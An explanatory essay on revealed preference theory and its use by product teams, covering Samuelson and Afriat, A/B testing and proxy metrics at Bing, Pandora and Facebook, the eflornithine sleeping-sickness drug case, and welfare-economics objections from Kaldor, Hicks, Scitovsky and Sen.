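# Revealed preference as a guide to what to build

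## What revealed preference means and how builders use it

Revealed preference is the idea that people's choices show what they want. Economists have used it since 1938 to describe what shoppers buy and to judge whether a change in prices or policy leaves them better off. People who make apps, websites and other consumer products rely on a looser version every day. They count clicks, purchases, minutes spent and return visits, and they build more of whatever increases these numbers.

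Often this works well. But a person can choose something every evening for a year and still wish, on reflection, that he had spent those evenings differently. A team that follows his behaviour will then give him more of what he would rather have less of. It is hard to know, for a particular product and measure, whether users' combined behaviour matches what they would choose on reflection.

### Samuelson's proposal

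Revealed preference theory came out of an argument about what economists can observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* divides the history of consumer theory into three stages. Economists in the 1870s treated utility as a felt quantity of pleasure, which nobody could observe. Their successors in the 1930s and 1940s dropped the quantity and kept only a ranking, in which a shopper prefers one basket to another by no particular amount. But nobody could observe the ranking either, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson, a young economist at Harvard, proposed to do without it. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had stopped claiming to know utility by introspection, and he saw no better reason to trust introspection about rankings.

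Samuelson's replacement starts from purchases. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods, A and B, and buys A, she has revealed a preference for A over B. He asked only that she be consistent. If she buys A when she could have bought B, she should not buy B on another day when she could have bought A. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. If prices have changed and she can no longer afford A, buying B does not reveal a preference for B over A.

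Revealed preference yields conclusions about welfare, meaning how well the shopper's life goes for her. According to Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she could still afford her old basket after the change but bought a different one, she is better off by her own judgment. She is worse off if she could have bought the new basket at the old prices but didn't. If neither condition holds, an observer can't tell from her purchases whether she gained or lost.

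### Two trips to the shop

The test needs only simple arithmetic. Imagine a shopper who buys only bread and cheese, where (2,4) means two units of bread and four of cheese. On her first trip, bread costs 1 per unit and cheese costs 2. She buys (2,4) for 10, when (4,2) would have cost 8. On her second trip, the two prices are swapped. She buys (4,2) for 10, when (2,4) would have cost 8.

On the first trip she revealed a preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and on the second trip the reverse. The weak axiom fails. (She is an odd shopper: each time she buys more of whichever good is dear.)

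If the shopper always prefers more food, no single goal can explain both of her choices. A utility function would represent that goal by giving every basket a score, with higher scores for baskets she likes better. On the first trip, (4,2) would have left her with 2 to spend, enough for two more units of bread, so she could have had (6,2). She chose (2,4) instead, so (2,4) must score at least as high as (6,2), which scores higher than (4,2) because it has more food. On the second trip, she chose (4,2) when she could have had (2,6), so by the same reasoning (4,2) must score higher than (2,4), contradicting the first result.

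Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without an assumption such as "more is better", the theory has no testable content. A shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything, so every set of receipts would be consistent with the theory.

The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so it can miss a longer loop, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe how Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to such loops in 1950. Houthakker, like Samuelson, assumed that the economist knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked with a finite list of purchases, which is more realistic. He proved that if the list contains no loop in which some rejected basket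 was strictly cheaper than the one bought, some well-behaved utility function accounts for every purchase. If the list does contain such a loop, no utility function in which more is better will fit.

Afriat's theorem also comes with a recipe for building the function. For each purchase *t*, look for a score *u*<sub>t</sub> and a positive weight *λ*<sub>t</sub> such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

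*u*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>t</sub> + *λ*<sub>t</sub> × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of trip *t*, minus cost of basket *t* at those prices).

For the shopper above, the difference in cost is 8 − 10 = −2 both times, so *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>1</sub> − 2*λ*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>2</sub> − 2*λ*<sub>2</sub>. Adding the two inequalities cancels the scores and leaves 0 ≤ −2*λ*<sub>1</sub> − 2*λ*<sub>2</sub>, which is impossible for positive weights.

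Suppose instead that she buys more of whichever good is cheaper, choosing (6,2) on the first trip and (2,6) on the second. On each trip, the basket she buys costs 10 and the other would have cost 14. The inequalities hold with both scores at 0 and both weights at 1. Leaving out a constant, the recipe then gives each basket a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, bread plus twice the cheese and twice the bread plus the cheese. With 10 to spend, she can't afford a basket that scores above 10 on either trip, and both baskets she bought score exactly 10.

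She behaves as if she did this sum, though she presumably doesn't do it in the shop, and other formulas would fit her two receipts equally well. One slip in a year of shopping is also enough to fail the exact test. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* therefore describes measures of how close a set of choices comes to being consistent. The inconsistent shopper is well short of consistent, since the basket she turned down was 20 per cent cheaper each time.

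### Four inferences from behaviour to a product

Few product teams run Afriat's test. They have data on engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, session length and time spent. The team behind a recipe app, for example, might notice that users spend far more minutes on videos of elaborate cakes than on videos of weeknight dinners, and decide to build a tab for cake videos. That decision rests on four inferences: from behaviour to preference, from preference to the person's welfare, from one person's welfare to a total across users, and from that total to what to build.

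To infer a preference from behaviour, the team has to assume that each user had other options, noticed them and compared them. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of a manager who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one, candidate A's, ignoring the contents. An observer wrongly concludes that he prefers A to B. If the recipe app opens with a cake video, its users may likewise be watching it because it comes first. The economist in the shop knows the prices and the budget, so she can work out exactly what the shopper gave up. The team knows what was on the screen, but has no record of what else the user might have done with that quarter of an hour. Both observers must also assume that tastes don't change between observations. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen attacked the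 whole step from choice to preference.

Suppose the users do prefer the cakes. The team still needs to assume that the preference tracks their welfare, and consistent choices are no evidence that it does. Rubinstein and Salant give a deliberately extreme example of a person who has a clear measure of his own happiness but, because of a mental flaw or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that minimises it. His choices are perfectly consistent and would pass every test in the previous section, yet an economist who built a utility function from them would rank his options in the reverse order of how happy they make him.

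Economists usually infer welfare from choice using premises they seldom state. The economist Douglas Bernheim spells them out: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves. Given these premises, an economist who wants to know whether a woman is better off with a salad than with a sandwich only has to find out which she would choose. The appeal of this approach is partly moral. Bernheim and Rangel trace it to a respect for freedom of choice, the view that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what someone else would choose for him.

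The premises are more plausible in some settings than in others. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would account for a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list conditions under which the two are more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. A recipe app that autoplays the next video for a new user late at night meets at least three of these conditions.

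Aggregated demand is the sum of many people's choices, and calculating it involves assumptions because somebody has to decide whether to weight those choices by money spent, time used or number of users. The weighting can change the result. Suppose that each day 10 users watch cake videos for an hour each, and 100 users look up a dinner recipe for three minutes each. Cakes rank first by time, with 600 minutes to 300, but dinners rank first by number of users, with 100 to 10. Neither weighting measures how much the cakes or the dinners matter to anyone.

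One advantage of totals is that individual mistakes can cancel out. The article by Beshears and colleagues, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist (2008), makes this point about people who are alike but make noisy, error-prone decisions. Their individual choices may be mistaken while their aggregate behaviour stays informative. This works only if the errors point in different directions. If the same autoplay setting nudges everybody towards cakes, data from a million users will measure the effect of the nudge more precisely than data from a hundred, but it will be just as wrong about what people prefer.

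A group doesn't have to behave like one person either. Economists long tested households as though each were a single shopper, but Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that this assumption is often inconsistent with the data. If one partner made the first trip in the bread-and-cheese example and the other made the second, each could be entirely consistent while their pooled receipts failed the weak axiom.

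When the team then decides what to build, it assumes that what people did with the existing app predicts what they will do with a different one. It also assumes that minutes watched will still mean what they did before once the team uses them to guide its decisions. Minutes are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the team cares about, and people trying to raise a proxy can often do so without improving what it stands for. Finally, the team assumes that its logs cover everyone who matters, but people who left the app or never joined do not appear in them. The logs also omit externalities, the effects of one person's choice on others.

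How much of this a builder needs depends on the aim. A company that only wants to forecast next month's advertising revenue can do so directly from people's behaviour, perhaps very accurately, without considering their welfare. But it does have to consider welfare if it claims to be giving people what they want.

### What people would choose on reflection

One remedy is to ask people what they prefer, in a survey or a rating. The answers are called stated preferences. They can cover things that logs don't record, such as regret or a wish for a product that doesn't exist yet. But people lose nothing by stating a preference inaccurately. For example, a user can say in a survey that he wants healthy recipes without having to give up cake.

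A reflective preference is what a person would choose on reflection. It is the most sensible standard for judging behaviour, but nobody can observe it directly, so researchers specify a way to test it. There are five main ways.

The simplest evidence is a plan made in advance. For example, a builder might ask someone on Monday, three days before the temptation, how they want to spend Thursday evening. But plans take little effort to make, and people make optimistic ones. A commitment is stronger evidence because the person gives something up for the plan by restricting their later choices, for instance by blocking an app. However, people who do not foresee their own lapses see no reason to commit. A judgement in hindsight comes from someone who knows what the evening was like, though memory and mood affect it.

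Researchers can also look at what people choose with fuller information. Bernheim describes a woman who picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it. The box holds pears, and if she looked inside she would take the red box, which holds apples. Her judgement about fruit is sound and only her belief about the boxes is wrong, so the choice she would make after looking deserves more weight. Experience can also give people the information they lack. Beshears and colleagues include choices made after long experience among their ways of identifying a person's interests, along with informed choices, self-reports, and active decisions, in which people must choose for themselves instead of letting a default stand.

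The remaining method is to ask people to choose one rule for everyone, themselves included. This can bring out preferences that no individual choice could reveal. Rubinstein and Salant show why with a two-player game, which can be adapted to messaging apps. Two friends both use app B. Each would be happier if they both used app A, but being on different apps is worst of all, so neither moves. Their behaviour reveals that each wants to be on the same app as the other, but not that both would prefer A, because neither controls what the other does.

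These methods can disagree, and poor measurement isn't the only reason. Bernheim doubts that people have a settled preference before they are asked. For example, a user of the recipe app might plan on Monday to cook on Thursday, then spend Thursday evening watching cake videos until midnight, having turned down the offer of a blocker. On Friday he says that he enjoyed himself and regrets nothing. But when he is shown his total viewing time for the year, he is appalled, and he would vote for a one-hour limit on everybody. A researcher who had asked only about his plan would report a gap between behaviour and reflection, while one who had asked only on Friday would report none.

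## Live product experiments and the case for following behaviour

Because tests of a reflective preference can disagree, a builder has some reason to rely on what people do instead. The best argument for this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that a central planner could not run an economy well because the planner would never have the facts he needed. Many of these facts are local and soon go out of date. For example, a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers knows which ship has room this week, and hardly anyone else does. People also pursue "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

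Hayek thought prices solved much of this problem. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and factories across the world use less of it without anyone telling them why. Buyers act on what they know about their own businesses, and their decisions change the price everyone else faces.

A product team is in a position similar to the planner's. A woman using the recipe app knows that she has twenty minutes, half a cabbage and a child who won't eat onions. She takes all of this into account when she skips three recipes and cooks the fourth, so the team can learn that the fourth suited her better without knowing her circumstances.

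But Hayek also held that knowledge of this sort "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statistics combine things that differ in important ways. Average minutes per user is such a statistic, and a team that uses it to choose one design for everybody is still planning centrally, though with better data. Hayek's argument supports giving users real choices more directly than it supports giving them all the design that raises the average.

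Surveys, where a wrong answer has no consequences, are open to hypothetical bias, in which people may say they would do one thing and then do another when the choice is real. In slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the economist Avinash Collis gives this bias as a reason to run field experiments. It is a good reason to distrust people's forecasts of what they would buy or use, but a much weaker reason to ignore a user who says he regrets what he did last night, since he isn't forecasting anything.

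A designer who removes cake videos because he thinks people should be cooking dinner replaces users' preferences with his own. He may be right about dinner, but he is guessing about thousands of strangers, and live experiments give a fair idea of how good such guesses are.

### How an A/B test works

An A/B test shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose the recipe team wants to know whether to add its tab for cake videos. It runs each user's ID through a scrambling function and uses the result to assign half of them to a control group, which keeps the existing app, and half to a treatment group, which gets the tab. Each user sees the same version on every visit. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how much they like cake.

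Companies often test a change on a small share of their users first. Microsoft described trying a change to its search engine, Bing, on a small group before extending it to about 10 per cent of users for two weeks, with another 10 per cent as the control (Bing, 2013).

The team also has to choose a metric, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) call the overall evaluation criterion in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook drawing on experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn. The metric has to be measurable within a week or two, and the company has to believe that raising it will achieve its long-term goals. Say the recipe team picks visits per user.

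Suppose that after two weeks the control group averages 4.00 visits and the treatment group 4.06. The effect is 0.06 visits, or 1.5 per cent. To see whether chance could account for it, the team compares it with the standard error, the typical size of a difference that would arise by luck. If visits have a standard deviation of 5 and each group has 50,000 people, the standard error is

√(5²/50,000 + 5²/50,000) ≈ 0.032.

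By the usual convention, an effect is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 0.062. The cake tab's effect is just below that threshold. With 200,000 people in each group, the standard error would halve and the same effect would easily be significant. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put typical improvements to key metrics at between 0.1 and 2 per cent, so large sites need large samples to detect them.

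The team then gives everyone the tab if visits have risen reliably and nothing else it cares about, such as crashes or loading time, has got worse. Otherwise it usually drops the idea or tries another version.

Live experiments are better than watching ordinary use because they assign users at random. Microsoft found that Office 365 subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more of both and also have more reason to stay.

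### How often the experts are wrong

Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, although product developers had thought each one worth trying. At Bing and Google, where earlier teams had already found many of the easy gains, the figure was about 10 to 20 per cent on some measures.

They also overlook good ones. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested lengthening the headlines of adverts by joining each one to the first line of the text below it. The idea got a low priority and sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, revenue was high enough to trigger an automatic alert that usually indicates a bug, but repeated tests confirmed the gain. Revenue had risen by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

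At Amazon, Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was already in a shopper's basket. A senior vice-president of marketing thought it would distract people from paying and forbade further work on it. Linden tested it anyway, and the recommendations won by a wide margin.

These cases are strong evidence against letting a manager overrule users on a hunch. They are weaker evidence of what users want, because the company chose the measure of success. Bing's headline change increased advertising revenue without significantly hurting the measures of user experience. It may also have helped people find what they were looking for, but we can't tell that from revenue. Users can also be glad to have a feature that doesn't improve the metric it was tested on.

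### The bug that raised revenue

In another Bing experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Two of Bing's top goals at the time were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug would have counted as a success by those standards.

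People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. The adverts looked more relevant beside worse results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the total into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

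A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the design fixes how many people are in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous because they rise when people struggle and fall when people either find the answer quickly or give up. The team made the remaining measure, sessions per user, a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

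Suppose, for illustration, that bad results cut sessions per user by 3 per cent and raise queries per session by 14 per cent. Total queries would still rise by almost 11 per cent (0.97 × 1.14 ≈ 1.106), so a team that tracked only that total would miss the drop in sessions.

Typing a second query is sensible when the first one fails, and doesn't imply that the person is weak-willed or confused. It shows that she would rather search again than go without an answer, but not whether she likes the results, because she wasn't offered a choice between good results and bad ones. Returning the next day is better evidence that she likes them, because she could easily use another search engine. Returning would be weaker evidence for a product that has no close rival or that people open out of habit.

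Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued that Facebook, which owns Instagram, knows better than anyone that what users do is a far more powerful indicator than what they say they want. Instagram users ask for a feed without algorithmic sorting, but they scroll further and use the app more when an algorithm sorts it. The blog post *Revealed and Stated Preferences* quotes Thompson and accepts this as a description of behaviour, but rejects it as a guide to what a company should do. The post, which draws partly on a Christian view of human desire, points out that children often make self-destructive choices and that growing up largely means learning to resist such impulses.

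Thompson is probably right about prediction. If people complain about a redesign and then use it more, their complaints were a poor forecast of usage. But the charge of substituting an outsider's taste doesn't apply here, since the complaints come from the users themselves. It also isn't obvious what the extra scrolling means. Somebody may scroll further because the posts are good, or because she has to get past forty of them to reach her sister's photographs.

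### What months of extra advertising do

Two weeks may also be too short for users to react. Google's search-ads team worried that people who see poor adverts gradually stop looking at adverts at all, which it called ads blindness. This is hard to measure in an ordinary A/B test because the immediate effect of showing more adverts is much larger than the slow change in how people respond to them.

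*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways round the problem. The simpler is to show two groups different adverts for several months and then show both the same adverts. If one group still clicks less, its members must have learned to do so during the earlier period. However, the team gets no result until the end. To follow the learning as it happens, the team also shows the new adverts each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old ones, and compares them with people who have seen the new adverts all along. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in clicks reflects their past experience.

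Most of these studies lasted about three months. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured quality by the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. This is Google's own account, but the company removed adverts that a short test might well have favoured keeping.

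Pandora, the American internet radio service, ran a longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 34.4 million listeners. Nine groups, each with 1 per cent of listeners, got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break. A tenth group kept the existing schedule. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile app, so in practice the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour.

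By the last month, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening on Pandora by 2.08 per cent. About 40 per cent of the drop came from listeners who had stopped altogether, 42 per cent from fewer days of listening and 18 per cent from less listening on each day.

Listeners reacted slowly. At first, 1 per cent more advertising lowered listening by about 0.02 per cent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, by which time it had grown to about 0.07 per cent. A one-month test would have missed about two-thirds of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening also took more than a year to stabilise.

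Even so, the long-run effect is small. The group with the most adverts heard 84 per cent more of them per hour than the group with the fewest, yet listened only about 4.5 per cent less in the final month. A company that cared only about the number of adverts played could respond to these results by adding more. Longer experiments give a better estimate of how users will respond, but that response may be too weak to protect them from something they dislike.

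Perhaps they don't dislike it much. Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied a search engine that made adverts less prominent for some of its 3.3 million users in the experiment. They concluded from people's behaviour that, at the margin, users preferred the version with more advertising. Adverts on a search page can be useful answers, especially from newer websites, which were more likely to advertise. Anyone who had cut them on the assumption that everybody hates adverts would, on this evidence, have made the product slightly worse. (After the Bing bug, one would want to know that users had come back more, and had not merely searched more.)

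An experiment at Facebook lets us check behaviour against a different kind of choice. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users almost free of adverts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) found that the users they surveyed who saw adverts spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those in the almost advert-free group, so judged by time spent, adverts make the product noticeably worse.

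The researchers then offered 53,166 users in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. To avoid hypothetical bias, they told people that the offer might be carried out, and they carried it out for a randomly chosen 2 per cent of the answers. The median price was $31.04 among users who saw adverts and $31.95 among those who didn't, a gap that chance could easily explain. The study could reliably detect only a gap of about $3.18 or more, so adverts may still make Facebook slightly less valuable to users. Five of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. Still, measuring time and measuring money led to different conclusions about the same adverts. One possible reason is that people leave Facebook when they follow an advert to a shop, which lowers the time they spend there without making Facebook worth less to them.

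Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, got a similar result without relying on Facebook to run the experiment. They recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension. Where the extension hid 82 per cent of adverts, people spent only 6 per cent more time on Facebook and asked for no more money to leave it. The effect on engagement remained weak through nineteen weeks.

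### Predicting the long run from the short run

Few companies will wait 21 months to decide on an advertising schedule. Many try to predict the long-run effect from early data instead, using what statisticians call a surrogate index. The recipe team might take last year's users and fit a formula, *f*, that predicts whether someone will still be using the app after six months from what she did in her first two weeks. It then applies the formula to everyone in a new two-week test:

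estimated long-run effect = average *f* in the treatment group − average *f* in the control group.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions this method needs. Surrogacy means that, once the team knows a user's predicted score, knowing which version she saw would not improve its prediction of her long-run behaviour. Bing's bug shows how this can fail. A formula that counts queries would give the same score to a user who types ten because she is curious and one who types ten because the results are useless, though the second is more likely to leave. Comparability means that the link previously found between early and late behaviour still holds in the new experiment, which is a strong assumption if the new product differs much from the old one.

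The source of the data also matters. A formula fitted to ordinary Office 365 records might link more crashes to people staying longer, and so give a higher score to a version that crashes more.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a cruder method that some companies use, which is to estimate the long-run effect on a metric by multiplying the short-run effect by a conversion factor. For adverts on Pandora, multiplying the first month's effect by three would have worked fairly well, but there is no reason to expect the same factor to work for a new way of choosing songs.

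*PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on checking the reliability of proxies, summarises a large test of the surrogate index at Netflix. Across 200 A/B tests with 1,098 treatment groups, predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with outcomes at 63 days 95 per cent of the time. For decisions to launch a change, the precision was 79 per cent, so the later data would not have supported about one in five of the launches recommended using the index. That is a respectable record for a method that saves seven weeks, but 63 days is not very long, and Pandora's listeners were still adjusting after a year.

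## A sleeping-sickness drug and the objections from welfare economics

Even a perfect forecast of what people will buy or use doesn't determine how much each person should count. A market weights people by the money they spend, which for some years left patients with a fatal disease without a reliable supply of a drug that could cure them.

Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection, in sub-Saharan Africa. Once the parasite reaches the brain, the disease is usually fatal without treatment. For about fifty years, doctors treated this second stage with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports that 5 to 10 per cent of patients have a severe brain reaction to the drug, and that about half of those die.

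Eflornithine is safer. Ebikeme (2014), in *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug*, traces it to researchers at the Merrell Research Institute in Strasbourg, who developed it as a cancer drug in the 1970s. It did little against tumours, but it cured infected mice. A doctor then took some to southern Sudan in his suitcase, gave it to twenty patients in fruit juice and cured most of them. In 1983 a Brussels hospital tried it on a woman in a coma whose doctors thought she was dying, and she woke on the third day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990.

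Five years later the manufacturer, Hoechst Marion Roussel, stopped making the drug. Veeken and Pécoul (2000), who both worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), write in *Drugs for ‘neglected diseases’* that it wasn't profitable enough, at a time when an estimated half a million people had the disease. Some accounts date the end of production to 1999, probably because the company made a last batch at the end of that year, enough for about 1,200 patients. The company passed the licence to the World Health Organization (WHO), which searched with MSF for another manufacturer and found none.

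Eflornithine then found paying customers as a cosmetic, because it slows the growth of facial hair. CDER's *NDA Approvals for Calendar Year 2000* (2000), a list from the FDA's drug centre, dates the approval of the cream Vaniqa to 27 July 2000. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold it for 54 dollars a tube, according to MSF. A different company had stopped regular production for patients five years earlier, so this was not a case of a company taking medicine from the dying to make face cream.

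The contrast helped campaigners all the same. In May 2001 Aventis, the successor to Hoechst Marion Roussel, agreed to donate eflornithine and two older drugs to WHO for five years. MSF's *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed* credits years of international pressure, which coincided with press attention to the cream. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the raw material for 60,000 vials, about a year's supply, according to The Pharma Letter's *Aventis and Novartis offer African drug aid*. Aventis later became part of Sanofi, and Sanofi (2020) announced a further five-year commitment. WHO's *Human African Trypanosomiasis* lists six current medicines for the disease, and manufacturers donate all of them. The newest treatment needs only one dose: DNDi's *Factsheet Sleeping sickness 2025* (2026) records that the Democratic Republic of Congo registered it in June 2026. (The cream has fared worse.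 *Generic Vaniqa Availability* (2026) lists it as discontinued.)

Even when eflornithine was free, few patients got it at first. A course required 56 infusions over 14 days and 14 litres of sterile saline, which most national health programmes couldn't afford to deliver. Simarro, Franco and colleagues (2012), in *Update on field use of the available drugs*, put the cost at about €554 a patient in 2010 prices. In 2001, when 97 per cent of second-stage patients got melarsoprol, treating a second-stage patient cost €28 on average.

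Doctors presumably wanted the safer drug, eflornithine, all along, though someone who saw only those usage figures might conclude that they preferred melarsoprol. WHO then packed eflornithine into kits with everything needed to give it, trained staff, and later supplied it with a second drug that cut the number of infusions to 14. By 2010 melarsoprol's share had fallen to 12 per cent. Deaths from treatment fell from about 5 per cent of patients to 0.9 per cent.

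### Weighting people by money

Under Samuelson's rule, a patient who can't afford a medicine reveals nothing about her preferences by not buying it. So production could stop without anyone misreading what any patient wanted. The problem arises when purchases are added up into market demand, which gives more weight to people who can pay more.

Suppose 100,000 patients with incomes of 500 dollars a year would each pay at most 5 dollars for a medicine, and 100,000 customers with incomes of 50,000 dollars a year would each pay at most 50 dollars for a cream. The patients would pay at most 500,000 dollars in total, and the customers 5 million. If the two products cost the same to make and a factory has room for only one, a company that follows demand will make the cream. To match the customers, each patient would have to pay 50 dollars, which is a tenth of a patient's yearly income but a thousandth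 of a customer's.

To compare what the two groups gain, we need an assumption about what a dollar is worth at different incomes. A common one is that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 1 per cent rise matters equally to rich and poor. The most a person would pay for something is the sum whose loss would exactly cancel the benefit, so

benefit = ln(income) − ln(income − payment).

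For a patient this is ln 500 − ln 495 ≈ 0.0101, and for a customer it is ln 50,000 − ln 49,950 ≈ 0.0010. Each patient gains about ten times as much as each customer, although she would pay only a tenth as much. The groups are the same size, so the medicine produces about ten times the total gain, the reverse of the result in dollars.

People's purchases don't prove that the logarithm is right. Afriat's recipe gives scores to one person's baskets, but doubling all her scores and weights would fit her receipts equally well, so nobody can use the scores to compare her gains with someone else's. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons had no scientific basis, and many of his colleagues agreed. But adding up dollars to measure welfare also compares people, because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a poor farmer as to a rich shopper, which is harder to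 believe than the logarithm.

### Weighting people by time

Many apps are free, so their builders often add up minutes of use instead of money spent. Suppose an app has ten users, one who spends 300 minutes a day on it and nine who spend 10 minutes each. The heavy user accounts for 300 of the 390 minutes, or 77 per cent.

Suppose a redesign raises his time by a tenth, to 330 minutes, and cuts everyone else's by a fifth, to 8. The total rises to 402 minutes. A team that judged the redesign by average minutes would launch it, even though nine out of ten users now spend less time on the app.

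Everyone has 24 hours in a day, but some people have far more time to spare than others, so measuring by time instead of money is less fair than it seems. Adding up minutes gives a lot of weight to someone with empty evenings and very little to a nurse with two small children, even though ten minutes may well matter more to the nurse than a fifth hour does to the other person.

The team could reduce the heavy user's weight by averaging the logarithm of each person's minutes. That average falls after the redesign, because nine people's minutes fall by a fifth and only one person's rise by a tenth. The team could also count how many people use the app more than before. Both are reasonable ways to stop one person from deciding the result, but they still measure use. Less use can be a good sign, as fewer queries sometimes were at Bing.

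### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Economists have tried to judge changes that help some people and hurt others without comparing their utilities. Two of their tests rely on hypothetical payments that nobody has to make. Under the test Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers so that nobody ended up worse off and somebody ended up better off. Under John Hicks's version, a change passes if the losers couldn't afford to bribe the winners to give it up.

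Suppose the factory already makes the medicine and its owners want to switch to the cream. The customers would pay up to 5 million dollars for the switch, and the patients could raise only 500,000 dollars to prevent it, so it passes Hicks's test. Kaldor's test depends on the patients' willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment they would take to give up the medicine. Their incomes don't limit that amount, and someone who expects to die without the medicine might refuse any sum. If each patient wanted more than 50 dollars, compensating them all would take more than the customers would pay, and the switch would fail Kaldor's test.

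In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky pointed out a stranger problem. A change can pass Kaldor's test, and once it is made, reversing it can pass too. Suppose Anna and Ben each prefer one loaf and one cheese to two loaves or two cheeses. Anna has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. A new policy would leave Anna with one loaf and Ben with two cheeses.

Ben gains from the policy and Anna loses. But the policy passes, because Ben could give Anna one of his cheeses. He would then have one cheese, as before, and she would have a loaf and a cheese, which she likes better than two loaves.

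Now suppose the policy goes ahead and Ben keeps both cheeses. Undoing it would help Anna and hurt Ben, but she could then give him one of her two loaves. She would have one loaf, as she did under the policy, and he would have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses. So undoing the policy also passes the test.

To remove the contradiction, Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. But the compensation is still hypothetical. A product team that launches a redesign because the total went up doesn't usually compensate the users it made worse off. In 2001 the company selling the cream did pay towards the patients' medicine, but only after a long campaign.

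Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to choose between projects, also adds up what people are willing to pay. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, call its claim to promote welfare "tenuous" because they doubt that satisfying a person's preferences is the same as making her better off. Their objection would apply even if everyone had the same income.

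### What one person's choice reveals

Amartya Sen had criticized an earlier step, the inference from choice to preference. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong. An observer might infer that each cares about the other's sentence, when each may care only about his own and be following a moral rule.

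In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act out of sympathy if you help someone because their suffering upsets you, and helping may make you feel better. You act out of commitment if you help because you think it's right, even though you expect to be worse off for it. (This is different from committing yourself to a plan by blocking an app.) Because people sometimes act out of commitment, an observer can't assume that what they choose is best for them.

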